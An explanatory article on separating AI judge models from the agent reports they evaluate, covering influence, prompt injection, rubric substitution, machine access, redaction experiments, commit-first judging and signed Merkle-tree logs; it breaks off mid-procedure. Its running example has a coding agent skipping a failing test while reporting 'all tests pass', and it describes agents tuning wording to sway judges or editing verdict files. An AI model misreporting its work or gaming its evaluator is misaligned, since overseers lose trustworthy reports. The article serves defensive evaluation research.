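# Separating an AI evaluator from the report it judges: redaction, committed judge models and trusted hardware

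## How a report and its evaluator become entangled

Language models now carry out long tasks, such as repairing software or running experiments, with little supervision. When a model finishes, it usually writes a report on its work, and somebody has to decide from that report whether to accept the work, reward the model for it or use the result. People cannot read thousands of these reports a day, so developers often have a second language model judge them, an arrangement known as "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). The verdict is useful only if it depends on the work. Separating the evaluator from the report means preventing other things from influencing the verdict, using methods from machine learning, cryptography and hardware design.

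The *reporter* is the AI system that produces the account. The *report* is whatever it hands over for judgement: an answer, a description of its work, a log, a stated confidence. The *evaluator* is the person, program or model that reads the report and returns a verdict, and a language model in that role is a *judge model*. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write a judge model as a function:

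R = P_θ(X, C)

X is the material being judged. C is the context: the instructions, the rubric (the list of criteria), any worked examples and the prompt template. θ is the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, and R is the verdict, which may be a score, a label, a ranking or a written opinion. The formula also shows where things can go wrong. The reporter writes X, whoever runs the evaluation picks θ and C, and someone owns the computer that does the calculation.

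### A coding agent and its judge

Suppose a customer complains that invoices dated the 31st turn up in the wrong month. A coding agent, meaning a language model that can read files, edit them and run programs, takes the complaint and works on it alone. An hour later it returns a change to the code, a one-line message ("bug fixed, all tests pass") and a log with eight entries:

1. Reads the complaint and restates it as a fault in the date function.
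2. Runs the test suite: 40 tests pass, 2 fail.
3. Opens the file that contains the date function.
4. Writes a note: "The cause is clear and the fix is straightforward."
5. Edits the date function.
6. Runs the test suite: 41 pass, 1 fails.
7. Marks the failing test as skipped, with the comment that it depends on a retired service.
8. Runs the test suite: 41 pass, 1 skipped.

A judge model reads the message and the log and outputs "accept" or "reject". If it accepts, the company adds the change to its software, and the agent's developer counts the run as a success and may use that success as a reward in the next round of training.

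The message is technically true, since every test that ran passed, but it doesn't show that the bug is gone. The fix may be fine if the skipped test really depends on a retired service. But if it is the test for invoices dated the 31st, the agent has hidden the bug. The eight entries don't show which is the case.

Researchers already study similar arrangements. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), judge models received real coding agents' code changes in three versions: alone, with the agent's own final message, and with a message the same agent had written about a different problem. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the judge read an agent's final reply and saved report alongside a measured record of which files the agent had opened, to catch agents that falsely claimed to have read files in full.

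### Four ways the verdict comes loose from the work

A report can become entangled with its evaluator most directly through its wording. Entry 4 of the log expresses confidence but contains nothing that anyone could check, and a judge that reads it may still lean towards "accept". This is *influence*, which can move the verdict without bearing on the quality of the work. Entry 6 gives *evidence*, a test result that can move the verdict because it bears on whether the bug is gone. Della Penna (2026) draws this boundary in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, saying that a report may inform a decision, but "it must not write its own answer key".

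One can test whether surrounding text influences a judge by changing only that text and keeping the work the same. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had the same judge rate an identical answer once on its own and once with other agents' comments beside it. If the added text carries no information about the work, any change in the verdict is due to the text's influence.

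Prompt injection is a cruder form of entanglement, in which someone plants instructions to the judge inside the material being judged. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) lists places where a grant applicant might hide such instructions, including white text on a white page, document metadata and hidden comment fields. The coding agent could leave a comment in the edited file saying that reviewers have already approved the change. The text can also come from someone other than the reporter. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that checked the work itself but still deferred to a false note from a supposed expert, which the paper attributes to over-trust.

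The main concern here is the reporting model, even if it has no plan to deceive. If training rewards accepted reports, it will tend to reinforce whatever wording gets reports accepted. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that a reporter has an incentive to distort its stated confidence when the same number is both scored for accuracy and used to trigger approval. A developer who knows the judge's tendencies can also tune the model's writing style to exploit them.

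Even if the log contains no persuasive language, a judge that is another copy of the model that wrote the fix may share its errors. In entry 1, the agent restated the complaint as a fault in the date function. If the real fault is in a time-zone setting, a copy of the same model may well make the same misreading, find the restatement natural and accept the fix. Its verdict would then just repeat the reporter's opinion. Judge models may also rate their own output more favourably than other judges do, a tendency called self-preference.

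A judge model can be more or less closely related to the model that wrote the report. Della Penna mentions a judge fine-tuned (trained further) on the reporter's earlier outputs. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers by AI research agents, asks whether it affects the verdict that the judge's developer also makes some of the agents being assessed. Often nobody sets out to exploit the relationship, and one model is used for both tasks because it is already available and paid for. But a developer that sells the agent and also supplies the judge has an obvious interest in a favorable verdict. Della Penna points out that a separate "evaluation" call provides little separation if the evaluator still receives the report, a summary of it, or a rubric that the report can alter.

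Substitution comes from what people do before and after the judge runs. Suppose the judge rejects the fix on Thursday and the company wants to release its software on Friday. The operator of the evaluation might try a second judge model with a more lenient rubric, get an "accept" and file only that verdict. The operator might instead delete entry 7 before the judge sees the log, or the developer might delete it from the archive afterwards, so that an auditor finds a clean history. Bicakci lists the same moves for grant evaluation: using a wrong model or rubric, filtering the submission, and having an insider alter scores after the model has produced them. Some of this happens by mistake, when a system is misconfigured, and the record looks the same.

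A substituted rubric can be hard to detect even when it is visible. Al Masoud and colleagues describe an attack that edits only the rubric's wording, so that the judge still performs well on a standard benchmark while its verdicts shift in the area the attacker is targeting. Often no technical safeguard prevents tampering. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposal for a common format for evaluating AI agents, acknowledges that its current release writes results to unsigned files that any party in the chain could edit. The party most likely to tamper is the evaluator's operator, or the agent's developer if it runs the evaluation itself.

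The last route is through the machine that runs the judge. The rubric, the hidden tests and the verdict are stored in files, and the judge's weights are in memory while it runs. If the coding agent works on the same computer and has permission to write to those files, it can change "reject" to "accept". It can also read the hidden tests and write code that passes them and does nothing else. The owner of the computer, often a cloud company, has even more access, because the software that manages its virtual machines can ordinarily read and alter the memory of whatever runs on them. Someone who changes the calculation while it runs can produce a false verdict even if every file on disk is the right one. Access therefore needs a different solution from substitution, although the two look alike from outside.

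Which measure helps depends on who the opponent is, since most measures move trust from one party to another. Redaction, the removal of parts of a report before the judge sees it, shifts power from the reporter to whoever does the removing. An operator who can strike out the sales talk in entry 4 can also strike out the skipped test in entry 7. If the operator publishes a binding record of the judge in advance, it cannot swap the judge unnoticed, but entry 4 remains just as persuasive. Protected hardware keeps the computer's owner out, but it does not correct a bad rubric. When a single company builds the agent, runs the judge and owns the machine, an outsider who distrusts that company has reason to want all of these measures.

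The parties' interests also conflict. Bicakci notes that an agency has good reason to keep its model and rubric secret, because applicants would otherwise tailor their applications to them, but that applicants and auditors have good reason to demand proof that the agency used the rubric it declared.

### Why separation cannot be total

Withholding the report and showing the judge only the code prevents the report from persuading it, but the judge still depends on the material it is given. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) analyses a judge that has only the submitted material and its instructions, and identifies two gaps. Some decisive facts concern the state of the outside world, such as whether the billing system now prints the right month. Others are in neither the text nor what the model learned in training, such as whether the company really retired the service in entry 7. More reasoning over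 the same text will not reliably supply either kind of fact, so the judge falls back on its prior expectations, which may count against a sound but unfamiliar solution. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) likens a judge that sees only the output to what the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called an "error-controlled regulator", a device that, like a thermostat, can react to a disturbance only after it shows up as an error in the result.

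So the judge must either inspect the work itself or read an account by someone who did. Inspecting the work directly helps a good deal, but it doesn't remove the reporter's influence, because the agent may have written all the code comments, test names and change descriptions that the judge finds in the repository.

Worse, the same sentence can both inform the judge and influence its verdict. Entry 7 discloses that the agent skipped a test, perhaps the most important fact in the log, but it also supplies an innocent explanation. Removing the entry would hide the skipped test from the judge, but if it stays, the judge also sees the explanation. The operator could keep only "marks the failing test as skipped", but the explanation is a claim that someone could check, and if it is true, the agent deserves credit for it.

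Guerra and colleagues draw a parallel with clinical trials, where the people who assess patients often do not know which treatment each patient received. The parallel is imperfect because an assessor can usually measure blood pressure without knowing who took the drug, while a judge of the coding agent's work often needs to read the passages that might sway it.

Separation therefore has to be conditional. For advisers whom an institution pays, Della Penna distinguishes the decision from the label that determines the adviser's pay, though a single verdict tends to merge the two. The report may influence the decision as much as its content warrants. But given the decision, the other advisers' evidence and the authorised outside data, the report should have no further effect on the label. In the coding example, the log may help the company decide whether to adopt the fix, while the agent's score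 comes from hidden tests that the agent neither wrote nor saw. Security engineers can defend AI agents against prompt injection by quarantining untrusted text so that it never steers the program. Della Penna observes that this option isn't available here, because the report is meant to affect the decision.

Any direct effect the report still has on the label is a leak. To measure it, Della Penna compares the label in use with a reference label that the report cannot affect, and defines the leakage ε as a bound on the total variation distance between their probability distributions across all possible cases. Complete separation would mean ε = 0. For an accept-or-reject label, the distance is the difference between the two probabilities of acceptance. If the reference would accept a given fix with probability 0.6 and the actual judge accepts it with probability 0.7, the leak in that case is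 0.1.

### Hashes, signatures, commitments and Merkle trees

The measures against substitution use a few cryptographic tools. A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. The widely used function SHA-256 returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whether the input is one log entry or the complete weights of a judge model. NIST, the US standards agency, expects an approved function to be one-way, meaning that nobody can feasibly find an input that yields a given output, and collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. If the company keeps the hash of the agent's log and someone later changes "1 fails" to "0 fails" in entry 6, the hash of the altered log will not match the stored one. Adding a space would have the same effect, because a hash depends on the exact characters,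 not their meaning. A hash offers no protection if the person who alters the log can also replace the stored hash.

A *digital signature* ties a file to the holder of a key. The signer computes the signature from the file's hash and a private key, which stays secret, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence, so the signer cannot easily disown it later. If the agent's developer signs the log at hand-over, the operator can no longer drop entry 7 unnoticed. The developer can still drop it, because it holds the private key and can sign a new log without that entry at any time.

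Neither tool guarantees that the log is true. If the agent invented the test run in entry 8, a signature on that entry would still be valid. *MemStrata* (2026), a paper on a memory system for language models, says of its own benchmark records that a malicious reporter could still fabricate a run or select the favourable outcomes.

Signature schemes can also become insecure over time. In August 2024 the US Secretary of Commerce approved two signature standards, FIPS 204 and FIPS 205, intended to withstand quantum computers. On December 2, 2026, US officials announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, though these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Anyone who wants a signed log to remain checkable for many years should choose a scheme that is likely to stay secure that long.

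A *commitment* is the digital counterpart of a sealed envelope. One party fixes a value now, publishes something that reveals nothing about it, and opens it later. Suppose the operator wants to commit to a judge configuration m, the complete specification of the judge's weights, prompt, rubric and settings. The operator draws a long random string r, joins it to m and publishes the hash:

c = H(r ‖ m)

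To open the commitment, the operator reveals r and m, and anyone can recompute c. The commitment is *binding* because a different configuration that fits the same c would amount to a collision. It is *hiding* because c gives no practical clue to m. The random string matters for hiding: without it, a curious developer could hash every plausible configuration and look for a match. (No scheme can be perfectly binding and perfectly hiding against an opponent with unlimited computing power, but real opponents have limits.)

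If the operator publishes the commitment c on Monday, receives the agent's report on Tuesday and opens the commitment on Wednesday, the agent's developer could not have written for the rubric and the operator could not have changed it in between. This partly resolves the conflict between secrecy and proof. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) combines these tools for a running model. The system hashes the model's weights at start-up and signs the hash together with a nonce, a fresh number that stops anyone from passing off an old signature as a new one. It does the same for each private input. The signing key is kept in protected hardware, and a procedure called remote attestation lets others check what software that hardware is running.

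A *Merkle tree* commits to many items with one short value, yet lets each item be checked alone. Take the last four entries of the agent's log, and let "+" mean joining two strings end to end:

```
                  root = H(h56 + h78)
                  /                 \
       h56 = H(h5 + h6)       h78 = H(h7 + h8)
          /        \             /        \
        h5          h6         h7          h8
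        |           |          |           |
     entry 5     entry 6    entry 7     entry 8
```

Each of h5 to h8 is the hash of one entry. Hashing these in pairs gives h56 and h78, and hashing those two together gives the root, which the agent's developer publishes at hand-over. To show an auditor only entry 7 later, the developer hands over that entry with h8 and h56. The auditor hashes the entry to get h7, hashes h7 and h8 together to get h78, hashes h56 and h78 together, and compares the result with the published root. If they match, entry 7 is the one that went into the tree, in the same position.

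The full log of eight entries needs a tree one level taller and three hashes per proof. A million entries would need about twenty hashes per proof, since the number grows with the logarithm of the number of entries. A short entry such as "41 pass, 1 skipped" is easy to guess, so each entry should get its own random string before hashing, as with commitments. A Merkle tree covers only what somebody put into it. If the agent ran the test suite ten times and logged only three of the runs, the tree would still verify.

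Redaction addresses wording that sways the judge, and using a different judge model addresses the problem of a judge related to the reporter. Commitments and signatures guard against substitution when combined with a check that the committed judge actually ran. Protected hardware guards against people with access to the machine.

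## Redaction: what changes when the judge sees less

A judge model's verdict can depend on anything in its prompt, so the simplest way to stop something from affecting the verdict is to leave it out. In the formula R = P_θ(X, C), redaction changes the material X or the context C, but not the weights θ. An operator can delete a passage, put a placeholder in its place, or have someone rewrite the text without it. Choosing what to remove is the difficult part. The table sorts the usual candidates, with examples from the invoice bug.

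| What the operator could withhold | Example | Mostly evidence or mostly influence? |
|---|---|---|
| The reporter's account of its own success | "The cause is clear and the fix is straightforward" | Influence, apart from any checkable claim in it |
| Earlier scores | "Second attempt, previous score 2.5" | Influence, if the work has changed since |
| The author's identity | The name of the model or its developer | Influence |
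| The stakes | "A rejection will delay Friday's release" | Influence |
| Other agents' opinions | "Looks good to me" | Influence, unless the other agent found something |
| Raw tool output | The test results in entries 2, 6 and 8 | Evidence |
| The final outcome | Whether the finished change passed a test | Evidence about the work, but it spoils a separate opinion on the process |
| The task and its source material | The customer's complaint | Evidence |

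Some of these rows are judgement calls. For instance, an earlier score is decent evidence if a competent judge gave it to the same version of the work. Experiments can settle part of the question.

### Scores, stakes and other people's opinions

Judges often see earlier scores by accident. An agent revises rejected work, and the old score is still in the prompt when the judge reads the new version. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They had eight models rate 20 fixed texts from four kinds of task on a scale from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One prompt contained only the task, the text and the rubric. Another added that the text was a revision. A third also gave an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers drew this score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it carried no information about the text. Of the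 192,000 calls they made, 185,271 returned a usable score.

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the full metadata. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points on average and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, but Llama-3.3-70B's fell by only 0.03. Small drops can push a text below the pass mark, and Claude's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. Code review was the least affected category, with a shift of 0.05 points compared with roughly 0.3 for the others, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who judges coding agents. The third prompt also added the attempt field, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the shift came from the prior score itself. It also doesn't test high prior scores, because every prior score shown was a failing one.

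The same researchers then used 441 human-labelled samples from a real system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 that an older classifier had got wrong. It corrected 21.6% of these when the prompt contained no metadata and 11.3% when the prompt included the old wrong label. It labelled 167 other samples correctly without metadata, but switched 17 of them to a wrong label when the researchers planted that label in the prompt.

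Deleting metadata the judge doesn't need is more dependable than telling the judge to ignore it. In the compliance task, such a warning reduced the average loss of accuracy to zero, but seven of 163 correct labels still flipped to the planted one. On the one summary where Kapetanovic and colleagues tried the warning with numerical scores, it did not reduce the shift, which was 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the shift to 0.63.

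The consequences of a verdict have even less to do with the quality of the work. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judge models label the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe under four system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a task). One prompt was neutral. Each of the others added a short note saying that low scores would get the evaluated model retrained, that low scores would get it permanently shut down, or that high scores would get it released to millions of users. On HarmBench, a set of requests for harmful content, the judge DeepSeek-R1 flagged 33.1% of the subtly harmful responses under the neutral prompt and 23.3% under the one about wide release, although the researchers had expected that note to make judges stricter.

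The overall pattern is weaker than this result. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points towards leniency, but their full tables give a smaller shift for at least one judge (about 1.3 points for Qwen2.5-72B under the retraining note, compared with 2.5 in the summary). On MT-Bench, a set of general questions, judges mostly became stricter about refusals. Some of the leniency was also an improvement, since Qwen2.5-72B wrongly flagged 10% of the safe HarmBench responses under the neutral prompt and 7.3% under each of the other prompts. A change in verdicts therefore doesn't by itself show that the judge has become less accurate.

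An operator should worry more about how hard the influence is to see. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and a keyword search of 4,560 of these traces found no mention of the consequences. Anyone who reads the judge's reasoning to check for this kind of pressure will probably miss it. The note contains no information about the response, so an operator can remove it without withholding anything the judge needs.

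Kapetanovic and colleagues cite work by Germani and Spitale in which models' agreement with a text fell from 95% to 15% when the researchers attributed the same text to a different source. This is a good reason to remove the author's name, although removing it barely changes a judge's preference for its own output.

Other agents' comments are harder to classify, because one of them may have spotted a real fault. In an experiment by Guerra and colleagues, six simulated peers all gave the correct answer to a question, all gave the same wrong answer, or split evenly. When Mistral-7B saw the peers' answers, it raised its ratings of an unchanged answer if the peers were right and lowered them if the peers were wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite. Because the models' ratings shifted in opposite directions, an operator can't fix the problem by subtracting a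 standard correction from every score.

Hiding the peers didn't make these models good judges. Agreement among the four open-weight judges was still only 0.235 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. Guerra and colleagues also had them rate answers known to be right or wrong. On the five-point scale, the right answers averaged 3.91 and the wrong ones 2.32, a gap of 1.59 points. The gap grew to 3.30 when the judges also saw the benchmark's correct answer. Their main weakness was a lack of evidence, which redaction can't supply.

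### Tool output and the final outcome

Raw tool output is the part of a log that the reporter doesn't write, so it seems like the last part to remove. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, tested what a judge loses without it. In 1,255 runs over 158 tasks, agents received a software project with an unfixed bug and had to write a test that would detect it. The researchers graded each test using material that neither the agents nor the judges saw. Only 208 tests were good, meaning that they failed on the buggy code, passed once the real fix was in place, and still failed after an unrelated change.

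A judge then read the record of each run and scored the quality of the work. To check the scores, Yan and colleagues used AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen good run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 32-billion-parameter judge Qwen3-32B reached 0.728 when it saw the whole record.

Next they replaced every piece of raw tool output with a placeholder. On the 1,151 runs that allowed a fair comparison between judges, the large judge's AUC showed no detectable change (+0.023, interval −0.030 to +0.079). The AUC of a 14-billion-parameter judge from the same family fell by 0.047 on the same runs, with an interval that excluded zero.

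A large judge may still need test results. The placeholders left the agent's own account untouched, and Yan and colleagues warn that the judge may have been relying on it. These agents were small open models that nobody had trained to please this judge. An agent whose training rewards accepted reports might well write a less faithful account. An operator worried about the account's influence on the judge would want the reverse test, which removes the account and keeps the tool output. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* comes closer to that, since its judges saw code changes with and without the agent's message.

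As an easy compromise, an operator could withhold the agent's description of how thorough it had been and give the judge simple counts of the agent's actions, which the software around the agent can record itself. Yan and colleagues logged eight such counts for each run, including how often the agent read files, searched the code or ran a test. The large judge's score improved a prediction from outcome and cost by 0.050 AUC, but by only 0.020 when the prediction already included the counts.

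Telling the judge the outcome, meaning whether the submitted test had run and failed on the buggy code, raised its AUC by 0.103, to 0.831. This was the largest effect of anything Yan and colleagues disclosed. It may be an improvement when the judge's verdict is the only input to a decision. But a company that asks for an opinion on the agent's process usually knows the outcome already. If the process score partly repeats the outcome, the company counts the same fact twice and mistakes the agreement for confirmation. Showing the judge the real fix, which Yan and colleagues had expected to be the dangerous leak, changed its AUC by 0.016, which is within noise.

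### The case against withholding

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* shows what can happen when the redactor removes something the judge needs. In its main experiment, two models wrote 1,080 responses to instructions with checkable constraints, such as a length limit or a required format. A judge commented on each response, the model that wrote it then revised it, and a program counted how many of the 1,664 constraints the revised responses met. The "blind" judge saw only the response, while the "informed" judge also saw the instruction. In a control condition, the model received only a request to revise. The researchers repeated the exercise with factual questions, where the blind judge saw the question but not the source material, and with arithmetic problems.

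| | Constraints met | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic solved correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| After comments from a blind judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| After a bare request to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| After comments from an informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| After a program's exact report of what failed | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On instruction following, the blind judge's comments led the models to fix 90 constraints and break 331, while the bare request led them to fix 98 and break 56. Repeating the process on a subset of 300 responses lowered the share of constraints met from 85% to 73% after one round, 71% after two and 68% after three. The share also fell, by 8 points, when the judge saw the user's request with only the constraints removed.

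The other two columns are less unfavorable to the blind judge. On the factual questions it did about as much harm as a bare request to revise, and on arithmetic it did much less. The experiments also withheld only the requirements or the source, which the table at the start of this section counts as evidence. They did not remove the reporter's praise of its own work. The study therefore gives no reason to keep entry 4 of the coding log, but it is a strong argument against also removing the customer's complaint as a precaution.

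Using a more expensive judge didn't make up for withholding the source documents. Three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, checked 1,100 claims with and without the documents. The researchers scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false claims a judge flags and the share of true claims it leaves alone, where chance is 0.5. All three scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them.

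A judge may not need all of the evidence, though. In one test, the judge saw only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. It kept 98% of the recall (the share of real errors it finds) that it had with the full text, but raised slightly more false alarms, 3.73 per error-free answer compared with 3.36. A redactor can therefore remove most of a source if it keeps the sentences most relevant to each claim.

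Replacing the removed source with other material is riskier than leaving it out. The judge raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer when it saw the source for a different item, compared with 12.4 when it saw no source. A reference answer isn't a safe substitute either. On news summaries, adding a correct human-written summary next to the article eliminated 82% of the precision gained from the article, because the judge began to flag true sentences that the summary didn't cover. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer.

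### Commit-first judging

The candidate answer can itself sway the judge, and no redactor can remove that. A fluent wrong solution invites the judge to follow its reasoning and agree. *Commit-first judging* changes the order of events. The judge receives the task alone, solves it and fixes its answer in a form that a program can compare. It reads the candidate afterwards and must reject it unless it agrees with that answer. (Nothing here needs a cryptographic commitment, although an operator could publish a hash of the judge's answer.)

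Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tried this on a judge that a model had learned to satisfy with wrong answers. When the judge worked through the problem step by step with the candidate answer visible, it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it committed to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2%, in an audit of 128 items. The candidate remained visible during the comparison, so the gain came from having an independent answer, not from hiding information. More judges didn't help. After training against a panel of three judges that all had to approve, the model got 73% of its wrong answers past the panel, up from 41%.

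In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (September 2026), Gozel asked whether anyone uses commit-first judging and what its drawbacks are. Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, examined the default judge prompts in eight popular software packages. The method could apply to 24 of these prompts, but none used it. Nine of the 24 had the judge reason step by step with the candidate in view, and all nine contain the same typing error, which shows that they came from one template.

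For the experiment, one model wrote small Python functions in twelve rounds of eight, and after each round a program kept the two best-scoring candidates as the basis for the next. Half of the score came from tests that the selection process could see and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Gozel then counted the candidates that scored at least 0.8 but failed a set of hidden tests. Two of the four tasks were so easy that the model got them right from the start. The others gave these counts, out of 96 candidates in each of two runs:

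| Task | Ordinary judging | Commit-first judging |
|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping number intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 |
| Reading durations such as hours and minutes from text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 |

Under ordinary judging on the interval task, the judge quoted the faulty line, correctly described what it did, and gave it as a reason for a perfect score. Commit-first judging fixed this because the judge's own solution was correct. On the duration task, the judge's own solution accepted malformed input, so candidates with the same fault matched it. In one run, the candidates ended with the same score on the hidden tests as the judge's solution, 0.667, while the evaluation score was 0.99.

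The method therefore works only as well as the judge can do the task. Gozel proposes testing this beforehand by having the judge solve the task a few times and marking its attempts against checks it hasn't seen. The test cost pennies. Claude Opus 4.8 solved the duration task in none of three attempts, a clear warning. But it solved the interval task in only one of three, so the perfect result there may be partly luck, because each run relied on a single committed solution. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task in all three attempts, and even under ordinary judging it wrongly passed only 4 of 96 candidates.

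In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge without the source material wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer and 54% when it also saw the question. The researchers suspect that seeing the question led the judge to form its own guess and grade the answer against it, though the two prompts also differed in wording.

Many reports have no single answer to match, since two good fixes for the invoice bug may not share a line of code. The judge could instead commit to a check, for example that an invoice dated 31 January must appear under January, and then look in the log for a test that covers it. The judge would then find it hard to overlook entry 7, the skipped test. Gozel did not test this variant.

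### Whether automated redaction removes what it should

If a log has fixed fields, a short program can drop the prior score or the author's name without interpreting anything. Free text is harder to redact because a boast and a test result can share a sentence. An operator with thousands of reports will be tempted to give the job to another language model. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) measures how well models redact text. It contains 514 real texts, mostly company and government emails, along with 187 policies on what must stay confidential and 8,053 statements that a reader could infer from the texts. A good redaction makes the statements forbidden by a policy impossible to infer and preserves the others.

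Masking, which blanks out sensitive words and phrases, removed between 36% and 52% of the forbidden statements, depending on the model, and kept 73% to 85% of the harmless ones. The surrounding text often still implied the masked content. Rewriting the text removed more of the forbidden statements but also lost more of the harmless ones. GPT-5-mini removed the most, 80.9%, after two rounds of rewriting, but kept only 37.6% of the harmless statements. Claude Sonnet 4 struck a better balance, removing 68.5% and keeping 55.8%.

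Two smaller findings matter for agent logs. Long logs may have to be redacted in pieces. When Jeon and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano redact texts this way, removal fell from 64.1% to 55.2%, because the model had no access to what later passages would reveal. When GPT-4.1 rewrote texts, 3.36% of the statements in its versions had no basis in the originals. A judge would treat such invented details as evidence, though they may be harmless in a privacy setting.

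RedacBench is about removing secrets, and its percentages may not carry over to phrases that merely sound confident, which may be easier or harder to remove than a fact that other sentences imply. Newer models may also do better. A more basic difficulty is that a model has to read a report to redact it, so the reporter's wording can influence the redactor too. Deleting text by a fixed rule avoids this and, unlike free rewriting, makes it possible to prove that the remaining text is authentic.

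### Choosing what to redact by ablation

Judges differ so much that operators have to test their own. The usual method is an *ablation*, which means removing one item, keeping everything else the same and measuring the change. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, explain why one measurement isn't enough. A valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit doesn't affect the quality of the work (invariance) and change it when the quality changes (sensitivity). Neither property implies the other. For example, a judge that accepts everything is perfectly invariant but not sensitive.

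Chen and colleagues had seven judges assess whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. At settings where the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits, they changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. They noticed edits that broadened a claim to more cases more often than edits that only made it more confident. This matters for judging agents' reports, where misplaced confidence is a large part of the problem.

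A workable procedure for the coding judge looks like this:

1. Collect finished pieces of work whose correct verdict comes from something other than a judge, such as hidden tests. Include borderline cases, because Gupta and colleagues saw the largest shifts on ambiguous responses.
2. Prepare two prompts for each piece of work that differ in one item. Where possible, fill the gap with neutral text of the same form. Keep the order of the rubric and the labels of the scores constant, since *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) identifies both as sources of bias.
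3. Run the judge several times on each prompt. Record the verdict shift, meaning the change in the acceptance rate, and separately the change in accuracy.
4. Alter the work itself, for instance by putting the bug back, and check that the verdict follows under both prompts.
5. Repeat this for every judge in use, and once more with all the chosen redactions applied together, because items can interact as the reference summary and the article did.

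Suppose the set contains 100 good fixes and 100 bad ones, and the judge behaves as follows (the numbers are invented):

| What the judge sees | Good fixes accepted | Bad fixes accepted | Acceptance rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | 90 | 40 | 65% | 75% |
| Log without confident notes like entry 4 | 88 | 25 | 56.5% | 81.5% |
| Log without skipped tests like entry 7 | 93 | 60 | 76.5% | 66.5% |

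Removing either the confident notes or the skipped tests changes the verdict, so the operator should decide what to remove by the effect on accuracy. Removing the notes raises accuracy by 6.5 points, while removing the skipped tests lowers it by 8.5 points, so the operator should remove only the notes.

An average shift of zero may hide many verdicts that flipped in opposite directions, so the operator should also count the flips and compare them with those that occur when the judge reads the same prompt twice. A thousand calls on 20 pieces of work still give a sample of only 20. The result also holds only for the reporter that wrote these logs. If the developer later trains the agent against the redacted version, the operator will have to run the ablation again, because the agent may learn to put its persuasion into whatever the judge still sees, such as code comments and test names.

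Some items both inform the judge and influence it, as the explanation in entry 7 does. Guerra and colleagues suggest that the judge first rate the work without such material. The operator records that rating, then shows the judge the rest and asks it to rate the work again. If the verdict changes, a person can check whether the explanation is true, which for entry 7 means finding out whether the company really retired the service.

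## Proving that a redacted report is a faithful part of the original

To redact the invoice log, the operator needs a copy of it and permission to change it, so a reader of the redacted log can't tell what else the operator changed. The operator could have changed "41 pass, 1 skipped" to "42 pass", dropped entry 7 along with entry 4, or pasted in a clean test run from another task. The agent's developer may instead worry that an operator who wants the fix rejected removed results that favour it. An ordinary signature can't resolve either worry, because it covers the exact characters of the whole log and so fails after any change, including an honest deletion.

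A scheme for redacting signed logs should meet four goals:

- Whatever remains is unaltered, in its original order and from the same run.
- Nobody can work out the removed text from the data that accompanies the redacted log.
- The reader can see where something is missing.
- The operator can remove only what the signer allowed it to remove.

Visible gaps matter because a deletion can change the meaning of the words around it. If the operator could cut "1 skipped" from entry 8 without a trace, the judge would read "41 pass", and every character would be authentic. *Sanitizable Signatures* (Ateniese, Chou and colleagues, 2005) calls this kind of change a semantic attack and says that marking the redacted places is necessary to prevent it.

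### The invoice log, step by step

Suppose a recorder, a program that runs alongside the agent, writes the log and holds its own signing key. The operator wants the judge to see entries 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8. It withholds entry 1, the agent's restatement of the complaint, because the agent may have misread the complaint and the judge will get the customer's own words. It withholds entry 3 because that entry names an internal file, and the company doesn't want to send the name to a judge that another firm hosts. It withholds entry 4 because the entry's tone is confident.

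1. For each entry, the recorder draws a random string called a *salt* and computes a hash from the salt r, the entry's position i and its text: h = H(r ‖ i ‖ text), where ‖ joins strings.
2. It builds a Merkle tree from these hashes.
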